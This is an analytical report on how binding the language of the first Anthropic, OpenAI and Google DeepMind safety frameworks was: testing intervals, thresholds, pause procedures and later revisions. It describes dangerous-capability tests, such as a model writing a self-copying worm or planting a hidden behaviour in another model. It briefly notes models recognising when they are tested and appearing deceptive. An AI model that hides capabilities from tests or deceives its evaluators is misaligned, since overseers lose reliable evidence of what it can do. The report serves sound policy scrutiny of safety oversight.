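# How Binding Was the Language of the First Frontier Safety Frameworks? Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind Compared

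## What were the three frameworks, and why does their wording matter?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2023) published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three companies acted voluntarily. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had such a policy. Whether any of these frameworks bound its company depends a good deal on its wording, which makes sense only once the reader knows a few ideas that the frameworks share.

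### Models, tests and safeguards

"Frontier" is a loose term. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used it for general-purpose models that come close to or exceed the average ability of the most capable existing ones, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of skills. Their novelty is a large part of the worry, because developers learn much of what a new model can do only by training it. A company that trains a model to program better may also make it better at hacking. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper months before any of the three companies had a framework.

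The harms at issue are very large. Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic set its threshold at thousands of deaths or a similar amount of damage. OpenAI used the same dollar figure, or severe harm to "many individuals". Google DeepMind wrote of "severe" risks and gave no figure. Anthropic expressly left more everyday failings, such as biased or toxic output, to its other work.

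To find out whether a model could contribute to harm on that scale, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues used the term "alignment evaluations" for separate tests of whether it is inclined to do it. Some capability tests measure how much a model helps people. In one that OpenAI sketched, trained biologists try to write instructions for producing a dangerous biological agent, some using only a search engine and others also using the model, and the testers compare their success. Other tests give the model a task to complete itself. In one of Anthropic's samples, the model gets a command line and is asked to create a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Testers have to try hard to bring out a model's best performance, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can look incapable when it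 is only refusing.

A threshold is the level of capability at which a company's ordinary precautions are no longer enough. One of Google DeepMind's is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Companies test only at intervals, and a model can improve between tests, so they want warning in advance. Google DeepMind's term "early warning evaluation" means a test that a model should pass some way before it reaches the threshold. The intervals are usually measured in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase, while OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

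Mitigations are the safeguards that a company applies once a model is dangerous enough to need them. Security measures stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that in effect are the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model, for example by training it to refuse, filtering its answers, or offering it only to vetted customers. A company needs both because, as Google DeepMind pointed out, someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards the developer built in.

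### The responsible scaling idea

The parts already existed before 2023, but combining them into a promise that a company makes beforehand was new. The idea came from ARC Evals, a group within the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous capabilities. It published its account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and thanked it for its help. In December 2023, ARC Evals announced that it was becoming an independent nonprofit called METR.

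Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with the protections it has now. It also states the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models, or to go on making them more capable, until the protections improve. ("Scaling" covers any route to greater capability, including better tools and prompting, and not just bigger training runs.)

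METR's main example is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need to ensure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and develop no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. A developer that met both conditions could continue, which matters because such a model would probably also be very useful for medicine.

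METR also gives the example of a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. The developer might respond by confining the model to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both. For capabilities that could cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. Policy writers now often call promises of this kind "if-then commitments", as does *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

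METR held that a good policy should answer questions under five headings:

- Limits: which specific observations would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling?
- Protections: which of the current safeguards does the developer need in order to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: how will it catch the early signs of a dangerous capability promptly?
- Response: if a model goes past the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, is the developer prepared to pause, and to treat the dangerous model with enough caution?
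- Accountability: how does it make sure that it carries out its commitments, that key stakeholders can verify this, that third parties can criticise the policy, and that nobody rewrites it in haste or out of sight?

Part of the attraction was political, because people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry could both support a rule that stops development only when tests find danger. METR attached a condition to this argument, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" The emphasis is warranted, since METR conceded elsewhere on the same page that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch real warning signs without constant false alarms.

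METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation, since companies could try out tests and procedures quickly and governments could later adopt what worked. But it wrote that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI." METR edited the paragraph containing this statement a month after publication, because some readers feared it would seem to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate global pause. One obvious weakness of voluntary promises is that cautious companies slow down while careless ones do not. METR's advice on this problem included leaving some flexibility in the text of the policies.

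### The three documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0, took effect on 19 September 2023 and runs to 22 pages. It defines a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 there. ASL-3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous abilities. Each level sets out the security and deployment measures that its capabilities require, and the best-known promise in the document is to pause if those measures are not ready. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model, and it compared the whole exercise to "building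 the airplane while flying it". The remaining pages cover the testing protocol, internal procedures, sample tests and security.

OpenAI dated its Preparedness Framework 18 December 2023, labelled it a beta and called it a "living document". It has 27 generously spaced pages in three main sections. The first defines four tracked categories of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) and grades each as low, medium, high or critical. The second is a scorecard on which OpenAI would rate a model before and after safeguards, and the ratings would determine whether it could deploy the model or develop it further. The scorecard in the document is a mock-up, with placeholders such as "X%" instead of results, and OpenAI described its thresholds as "speculative". The third section, on governance, divides the work among a Preparedness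 team, an advisory group, the company's leadership and its board. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, the Preparedness team had four people at the launch, which came a month after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. At seven pages, it is much the shortest of the three. Google DeepMind called it "exploratory and based on preliminary research" and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. The framework has three components: identifying the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) at which a model may pose heightened risk without safeguards, testing models periodically to see whether they are approaching those levels, and drawing up a response when they are. The first CCLs cover autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity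 and machine-learning research. Separate tables describe five levels of security, numbered from zero, and four of deployment safeguards. The timing of publication may have been deliberate, since an international AI summit opened in Seoul the following week, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own.

The documents are closely related. OpenAI linked to METR's page and encouraged other companies to adopt similar approaches. Google DeepMind cited METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in its first footnote and thanked METR for its expertise. Each later team therefore had access to its predecessors' wording, which makes it a little harder to attribute differences in phrasing to accident.

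All three companies have since replaced these texts. OpenAI's framework is in its second version. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.4. Google DeepMind (2025), in a note added later to an announcement, dates version 3.1 of its framework to 17 April 2026.

### Why the words carried so much weight

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that test results would feed into risk assessments that "inform (or bind)" decisions about training and deployment, which left open whether companies would have to act on them. A company that only lets a bad result inform its decision can weigh it against the commercial cost of stopping and carry on, whereas one that has bound itself can't carry on without publicly breaking its word.

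In 2023 and 2024 an outsider had very little evidence of which of the two a company meant. No regulator had imposed the frameworks; Anthropic's statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the RSP as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". There was also no record of conduct, because the situations that mattered most had not come up. Anthropic wrote that its higher safety levels stood for systems "that have never been built before". Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, placed the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models". Since nothing had yet called for a pause, an outsider could check only whether a company had said it would pause when it should.

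METR had hoped that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave when scaling became too dangerous. A policy can be such a signal only if its wording rules out some courses of action. Otherwise, readers can't use it to predict what the developer will do, and nobody can point to a breach afterwards. The wording of the tests matters for the same reason. In later guidance, METR (2024) wrote that clear pre-commitments are meant to create public accountability, and warned that a developer may undermine that accountability by changing its evaluations after a model has crossed a threshold, when the pressure to get a convenient answer is strongest.

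Early readers judged the frameworks this way because they had nothing better to go on. Within days of OpenAI's launch, Zach Stein-Perlman complained in a forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, that he could not tell what the company was doing. He noted that OpenAI said it was adopting the framework, but that the text was "clearly underspecified", the evaluations were illustrations and there was no live scorecard. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, welcomed Google DeepMind's paper but found it "light on technical details" about how the company would run its tests, and doubted that anyone knew whether the technology to make it work existed yet.

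The companies' vague wording seems to me much easier to defend for thresholds than for responses. The science was young, as the companies admitted, and Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess". A developer that set exact thresholds in 2023 would quite possibly have got several wrong, and vague wording can honestly reflect what a company doesn't know. But a company can be unsure where the danger begins and still be clear about what it will do when it gets there.

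A framework's wording is also weak evidence of a company's conduct, since a company can honour a loose promise or break a strict one. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossed threshold, and applied heavier safeguards as a precaution. As of February 2026, however, there were no standardised external audits of whether companies followed their frameworks, and public information was scarce. Tests had also become less dependable because models more often recognised when they were being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' policies, found that commitments were still so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would decide or to establish whether it had kept its word. A company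 that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54% on that assessment's scale, three times the median.

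## What separates a commitment from a statement of intention?

When a company writes that it will test its models every three months, it may be making a promise or only describing its current plans, and the wording can be the same either way. If the company later stops testing, it has broken its word if the sentence was a promise, but has only changed its mind if it was a plan. Philosophers have a fairly good account of this difference. Most of it applies to the frameworks, although it is hard to identify whom a company is making its promise to.

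### Promising and planning

In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin imagined someone saying "I shall be there" and a listener asking, "Is that a promise?" The speaker could answer yes, or that he only intends to come, or that, knowing his own weaknesses, he only expects he probably will. The same four words can therefore be a promise, a statement of intention or a prediction. Adding "I promise that" removes the doubt. Austin insisted that saying these extra words makes the promise rather than describing it.

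"We commit to", a phrase Anthropic used repeatedly, works in much the same way. Where a company uses no such phrase, readers have to rely on signals Austin considered vaguer, such as adverbs, a document's title or the circumstances of the statement. Anthropic gave strong signals of this kind by introducing its policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and putting the word "commitments" in its headings. It also wrote that the internal forecasts it would make before each training run "are not hard commitments", which suggests that it meant some of its other statements as hard commitments. OpenAI's signals were mixed. It wrote that, as part of its "baseline commitments", it was "aiming to keep" the risk that remains after safeguards at medium or below, but elsewhere in the same document it stated the limit on deployment as a flat rule.

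John Searle, who developed Austin's ideas, held that the point of a promise is to undertake an obligation. *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, a university summary, lists his rules for promising, which keep this obligation separate from the speaker's state of mind. A person should promise something only if he intends to do it, but his words are a promise because they count as taking on the obligation, so someone who promises insincerely has still promised. On Searle's account, outsiders can therefore judge whether a company has made a promise without knowing what its executives privately intended, which they can't find out. Another of his rules is that a promise is out of place when it is already obvious that the speaker will do the thing anyway. A developer has its own reasons to find out what its models can do, so a promise to test them tells outsiders less than a promise to stop selling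 one.

Someone who receives a promise has a claim on the promiser. If Ann promises Ben a lift home, Ben may require her to drive him, complain if she doesn't, and release her if he no longer needs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys rival explanations of where this claim comes from. H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives the other person a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's choice in one matter. Thomas Scanlon traced the obligation to expectations. If Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect the lift, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, and both understand what she is doing, she must provide it unless he consents otherwise or she has a special justification.

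Ben gets no such claim if Ann is merely planning to drive his way. *Towards a History of Speech Act Theory* describes the views of Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher who called intending a solitary act and promising a social one. In his view, a person could form an intention with no other intelligent being in the universe, but could not make a promise.

The distinction is less clear once people announce their intentions. Austin listed "intend" and "plan" with "promise", though he wondered whether they belonged together, and wrote that somebody who says "I declare my intention" does commit himself. A plausible reading is that if Ann tells Ben her plans, she owes him sincerity and perhaps a warning if they change, but not the lift. Scanlon's account goes a little further, since it doesn't require the word "promise". A company that publishes a safety policy to reassure people, knowing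 they want reassurance, has gone some way towards obliging itself even if its verbs are soft. The verbs still matter, because they affect how much a reader can reasonably expect.

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, argues that a promise is always made to somebody, who must be able to refuse it. A corporate policy on a website has no such recipient. Nobody accepted Anthropic's commitment on behalf of the public, and it is hard to say who could release Anthropic from it. If in practice only the company can release itself, an old objection applies. Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever can bind himself can also release himself, so a promise to oneself doesn't bind. But Kyle Fruh argues that oaths create obligations without any counterparty, and a published safety policy may resemble an oath of office more than Ann's promise to Ben. In either case,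 readers can still ask whether a company said something definite enough for other people to hold it to.

### The if-then form

Most of the important provisions in the frameworks are conditional. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, summarizes the idea of responsible scaling as a rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, even if that means a delay. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant when he discusses their policies.

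A conditional promise is fully binding once its condition is met. Say Ann promises to drive Ben home if it rains. Once it rains, she owes him the lift, but they need to agree on what counts as rain.

Karnofsky's worked example shows how difficult this can be. It resembles METR's example of the would-be terrorist, but Karnofsky tries to specify where the danger begins. His "tripwire" is a model's ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that this person would have a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He also suggests that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. The safeguards he asks for are close to METR's, but he says a developer that can't provide them shouldn't even store the model.

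Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has reached this tripwire, because it would mean letting amateurs make and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes some substitutes. Testers could set volunteers laboratory tasks with a pathogen that doesn't spread among humans, though this is slow and expensive. They could also ask a human expert to play a future model over Slack, then use the transcripts to build automated tests. Most testers at the time did something simpler, such as checking whether a model could answer questions about biology or chemistry. Answering questions is much easier than guiding an amateur through building a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably not dangerous, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. A good score is much harder to interpret, because the company has to decide whether the model is dangerous or the test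 was too easy.

Anthropic ran into this problem within months. It wrote in its report on Claude 3, which Karnofsky quotes, that experts found it difficult to define strict pass marks for misuse tests. It had therefore set the pass mark low, so that a pass "would trigger discussion with relevant experts" and a review of transcripts. Anthropic's policy required more than a discussion after a pass, but a company that has to interpret a result before acting on it has some freedom over when its commitment takes effect.

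An if-then commitment also works only if someone writes the condition down in time. A forum post, *Retroactive if-then commitments*, imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to have the goals its developers wanted. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause as though they had made the commitment. But companies that don't pause aren't breaking a commitment, because they never made this one. The example does suggest why a company might want to commit to a response early. People can get used to a capability that would have alarmed them a few years before, particularly if it arrives gradually and sells well.

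### Six questions to put to a clause

The following questions help determine how much a clause commits a company to. They were written for this report, and neither the companies nor their critics adopted them as a standard.

1. What is the verb? "We commit to" and "we will" normally make a promise, "we aim to" reports a purpose, and "we may" leaves the company free. "We would" is the hardest to place, because it can lay down a rule for a hypothetical case or merely describe how the company imagines that case.
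2. Is the trigger observable? Anyone can check a date. Nobody can directly observe a model's ability to help a terrorist, so the company has to name a test result that will stand in for it.
3. Did the company fix its response in advance? Karnofsky points out that Anthropic and OpenAI specified which safeguards went with which capabilities, while Google DeepMind left itself to decide case by case.
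4. Does an "or" offer a way to carry on? A company that promises to stop or to do something easier can keep its promise by doing the easier thing.
5. Who judges whether a model has met the condition? A company that judges its own models can avoid the response, without breaking any rule, by finding that nothing triggered it.
6. Can the company change the text before it applies? Hobbes's objection comes back here. Karnofsky also thought that early policies could contain "escape clauses", which would let a company stop complying if a developer outside the system came close to overtaking it.

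The verb mainly affects whether a clause is a promise at all, while most of the other questions concern what the company promised. Philosophers of language call the first force and the second content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains, learning that somebody has made a promise doesn't tell you what they promised to do. So a company can use a very firm verb and still promise almost nothing.

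### How often would the companies test?

All three companies wrote a sentence about how often they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. These sentences are a good trial for the six questions because they address the same subject and differ only slightly, which makes the differences easy to see. The tests matter a great deal because a company that doesn't run them will never learn that it has to do anything else.

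| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "will conduct" | "will be running", then "would include" | "are aiming to" |
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4x | As often as needed, including any increase above 2x | 6x |
| Time between tests | 3 months | No fixed period | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Definition of effective compute | Yes, a rough one | No | Yes |
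| Safety margin in the tests | Aimed at 6x | No figure | 6x or 3 months |

Going by the verbs alone, Anthropic and OpenAI made promises, while Google DeepMind announced an aim. In Austin's scene, Google DeepMind would answer "No, but I do intend to be." But OpenAI's wording is less firm than it looks. It wrote that it "will be running" its evaluations continually, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", and that this "would include" whenever effective compute more than doubled. "Would include" may set a minimum, or it may only give an example of continual testing.

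OpenAI removed some of the doubt in its announcement, where it wrote that it would evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Stein-Perlman's forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, likewise summarised the rule as testing "at least every 2x". Neither sentence is part of the framework, but if promises work as Scanlon thinks, the announcement still matters a good deal, because it is evidence of what OpenAI wanted people to expect.

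The trigger, effective compute, can't be measured directly. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computing power a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as the model's prediction error on test data. Google DeepMind described a single figure that combines model size, amount of data, computing power and progress in algorithms, and estimated that a sixfold rise would mean a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI left the term undefined, so its own staff could disagree in good faith about whether a model had passed the twofold mark. OpenAI's broader duty to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change has a worse problem, because testing is the main way it would learn of such a change. If it tested too rarely, it might not find out.

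Anthropic's three-month interval is much easier to check than Google DeepMind's "3 months of fine-tuning progress", because one only has to compare dates. Google DeepMind's phrase probably means nearly the same thing, but it could also mean the amount of improvement that three months usually bring.

The response in these sentences is the test itself, and none of the companies specified it very tightly. Anthropic allowed for testing in stages, so a model that did poorly on a simple multiple-choice test might not face a more thorough one. OpenAI said it would test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for misuse and stripped of safeguards, which is a demanding standard, but the specific tests in its document were only illustrations. Google DeepMind had not yet defined its set of tests. None of the three sentences contains an "or" that would let a company skip a test. The "or" in OpenAI's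 sentence adds an occasion for testing, a "major algorithmic breakthrough", although OpenAI would have to decide which breakthroughs were major.

Each company also judged for itself whether a test was due. OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for designing and running tests, and its leadership the default decision-maker on everything. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to report to the board every quarter and point out any deficiencies in how the company was carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind named no responsible person or team. All three companies expected to revise their texts. Google DeepMind aimed to have its framework in operation only by early 2025, so it could have missed every testing interval in the second half of 2024 without contradicting anything it had written.

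Google DeepMind was only "aiming to" test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, but its safety margin depended on keeping to that interval. The company said it would design its tests so that it was confident a model would pass them while still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous capability. Suppose a model reaches that capability at 600 units of effective compute. It should then pass the tests by the time it reaches 100 units. If Google DeepMind tests it at 99 units and it doesn't pass, the next test comes at 594, just before the model becomes dangerous. If the company lets the interval stretch to tenfold, the next test comes at 990, long after the model has become dangerous.

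Anthropic left itself more room. It also wanted a sixfold margin, but it planned to test at every fourfold increase, so in the same example the second test would come at 396 units. The model could then grow by about another half before it reached the danger point. Anthropic said it wanted this slack so that training could safely continue during testing. A timely warning requires both an adequate margin and tests that run on schedule, but each company used firm language for only one of them. Anthropic "aimed to set" the margin at sixfold but worded the testing interval firmly, while Google DeepMind "will design" tests with an adequate margin but is "aiming to" run them on schedule.

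The three texts therefore differ in how easily a critic with full access to a company's records could show that it had broken a commitment by testing too late. Under Google DeepMind's text, the critic could fairly easily establish that a test was late, but the company could reply that it had only stated an aim. OpenAI could not so easily make that reply, but the critic would first have to show how much testing had been "needed", or settle what counts as a twofold increase in a quantity OpenAI never defined. Only Anthropic's sentence combines a firm verb with a fixed interval and a calendar date, so missing a test would break the company's commitment.

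## When did Anthropic's policy oblige it to pause?

Anthropic's best-known promise is on the second page of version 1.0, where the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. The words "we commit to" make this plainly a promise, but what it requires is less clear, because "and/or" could mean that Anthropic may go on training a dangerous model as long as it doesn't release it.

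The rest of the document rules out most of that reading. Containment Measures, which are mostly about security, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model of the level concerned. Deployment Measures, which protect against misuse, had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic therefore had to stop training if the Containment Measures were late, but if only the Deployment Measures were late, it could finish the model but could not deploy it until they were ready. In its list of initial commitments, Anthropic said without any "or" that it would pause training "before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures".

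The duty to pause therefore depended on what counted as adequate security. For ASL-3, Anthropic promised to make it unlikely that terrorists, criminals or other non-state attackers could steal the weights, and to make theft expensive for a state. A company with security that good could train a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe without ever pausing. Some critics thought this far too permissive, since a state can usually afford the expense. But Anthropic expected even this standard to be hard to meet, and described its ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to matter within a year or two.

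### From a warning sign to a pause

Anthropic's procedure for responding to a worrying test result had two steps, the second with four branches. As in the earlier example, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and that Anthropic has set its ASL-3 tests to catch it at 100, which gives the sixfold buffer. Anthropic tested the model at 60 units and found nothing, so the next test is due at 240 under the fourfold rule.

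At 240 units, the testers fine-tune the half-trained model, because it may otherwise perform below its abilities. They then give it the tasks in the policy's appendix. Anthropic listed five samples, each of which should take a human expert two to eight hours. The model gets ten tries at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 a try, and needs to succeed only once to pass. It writes a worm, breaks into a mock version of Anthropic's service through a database flaw, and adds a feature to a well-known piece of web software. It fails to set up a fake website that steals access keys and to plant a hidden behaviour in another language model. Three out of five is above the 50 percent mark, so the model has shown an ASL-3 warning sign. Training has continued during the tests, as the buffer allows, and the model is now at 300 units.

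If Anthropic has already implemented the ASL-3 containment measures, it makes sure they are active and continues training (step 1). If it hasn't, it must pause training and analyse how dangerous the model is (step 2). Anthropic has no choice about this pause and has discretion only from the analysis onwards.

Anthropic may conclude that the tests were too cautious (2a). Perhaps the model wouldn't be dangerous until 3,000 units, so the buffer was thirtyfold. Anthropic must then write new tests and revise the policy, with the board's approval, before it resumes training. Or it may conclude that the estimate of 600 was about right and the model is close to the danger point (2b). In that case the model stays at 300 until Anthropic has defined the next safety level and implemented its containment measures. The procedure has no time limit, so this pause would last as long as the security work took.

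The tests might also have triggered too late (2c). If the real danger point was 250, the model has already passed it. Anthropic must immediately lock down access to the weights and convene senior people, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to delete. Anthropic also promised to follow this meeting with an inquiry and a tighter policy.

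The last branch (2d) covered models that customers were already using. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated such a model, it had to stop supplying new customers and check whether existing uses were risky enough to count as a safety emergency. Even in an emergency, it promised only to add the minimum safeguards that would let existing customers continue responsibly. Anthropic expected to rarely have to withdraw a model, because with the buffer in place a model could pass the tests without yet being dangerous. That expectation is reasonable if the buffer is real. A strict rule would also have cost Anthropic more revenue on this branch than on any other.

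Neither branch covers the case where the analysis in step 2 is inconclusive, which is quite likely given how hard these tests are to interpret. On a literal reading, the pause then stays in force, because 2a lets Anthropic resume training only once it has confirmed that the model neither poses ASL-3 risks nor comes close to posing them. A company looking for an easy way out would have let training resume unless the analysis confirmed such risks.

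But even during a pause, Anthropic could keep selling models that had passed earlier tests. It said its partners would keep access to the models they already had while it worked on the missing safeguards. It is also unclear how much research it would have to stop. Anthropic, like METR, used "scaling" to mean more than bigger training runs, so a strict reader of the central promise might expect the company to halt any work that makes models more capable. But the response procedure covers only training.

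### Preparing for a pause

The ASL-3 containment measures also required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before it continued training a model that had set off the ASL-3 tests. This was a firm promise and an unusually easy one to check, since it depended on whether Anthropic had published a definition by then. Anthropic would have to pause training the hypothetical model at 300 units, no matter how good its security was, until it had described ASL-4 capabilities and worked out how to test for them.

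Anthropic already had a rough sketch of ASL-4. Such a model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, be able to survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or have weights that would massively boost a malicious AI programme. Anthropic warned that the final definition would probably be very different. It set no quality standard for that definition, so a poor one would also have kept its promise to define ASL-4.

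The promise about money is worded just as firmly but commits Anthropic to much less. Anthropic wrote that it "will manage our plans and finances to support a pause" if one proved necessary, but it didn't specify a reserve or how long a pause it should be able to afford. If it raised billions from investors who expected rapid growth, that could count as a breach, because the investors would resent a pause, or as compliance, because the money could help pay for one. Anthropic also promised to document and test its internal safety procedures, including the one for pausing training. This promise is more modest but easier to check, because staff would at least know whether the tests had taken place.

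Anthropic's policy required it to pause only once a test came back positive. Its internal forecasts, which it called "not hard commitments", could not trigger a pause. Even if its researchers had estimated a 90 percent chance that a planned model would reach ASL-3, Anthropic could still have started the training run.

Anthropic's policy is most loosely worded on security, which determines whether a pause begins and when it ends. The main text is firm enough, but the appendix that was meant to supply the details shifts from commitments to advice. It describes what "labs should" do at ASL-3, then commits to "the following security themes", which is vague enough to be hard to break. It then lists items using a mixture of "should" and "must", often without making clear who is responsible. The ASL-2 list, which applied to the models Anthropic already had, advised that bug bounties "should incentivize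 exposing flaws", but at least one early reader pointed out that Anthropic had no bug bounty.

### Did the text really require a pause?

Critics of the policy have argued that its text did not strictly require Anthropic to pause. They also argued that the policy did not make a pause likely, because Anthropic's leaders expected very powerful AI within a few years and would probably not pause for much of that time while rivals carried on. In their view, Anthropic and its employees had talked about the policy in a way that misled people who worry about AI, and perhaps some of the employees too.

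The first complaint is only half right about version 1.0. If a test was triggered and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training under any reading of the policy. But it could avoid a long pause by deciding that its security already met a standard stated partly in themes, by deciding that the test had been too cautious, or by changing the policy, which its board had the power to do. A company under pressure could do any of these in good faith if it was a little too optimistic about its own work, and nobody outside it had a right to overrule its judgement.

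Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in his October 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right". He thought a pause was worth more if people knew beforehand what would start it and what would allow work to resume, which a general call to halt AI development leaves open. Anthropic made a related argument when it announced the policy, saying that a company that has to solve the safety problem before it can continue scaling has a commercial reason to solve it. These are good reasons to prefer a conditional pause to an indefinite one, but they don't answer the critics, who questioned whether these particular conditions would hold once they became expensive.

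Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance offers some evidence of how strictly it applied the rules in the first year. The company admitted to four lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others, although the policy arguably required a formal update first. Some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no method that could predict a buffer with confidence.

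Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, and few companies would have reported it. The last two lapses are more serious for the pause, because the whole response procedure depends on a test giving warning in time, and a weak test may give none. Without a reliable buffer, nobody knows whether the hypothetical model at 300 units has another 300 to go or only 30.

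### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic replaced version 1.0 the same month. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) begins with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that hold the risks to an acceptable level. Both 2025 editions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) open with the same sentence. This wording is stronger than version 1.0's in one way, since it covers training and deployment without an "and/or". It is also vaguer, because a reader has to find out what level of risk Anthropic would accept.

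The larger changes were to the trigger. Anthropic lists them in the changelog of its latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026). Under version 2.0, the invented model's three successes out of five would no longer have triggered the higher standard, because Anthropic had decided that autonomy at this level didn't call for ASL-3 protection. They would instead have counted as a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards.

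Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science couldn't support a precise figure. It extended the calendar interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one made its teams put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

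These reasons are sensible, and an affirmative case is in principle the more demanding standard, because the people who want to continue have to show that doing so is safe. But it is harder to hold a company to. Anyone with access to the results can check whether a model passed half of a set of tasks, while whether an argument is good enough is a matter of opinion, and under this system Anthropic made that judgment.

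In version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than eight weeks later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Under the original promise, it would have had to define ASL-4 before this point. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

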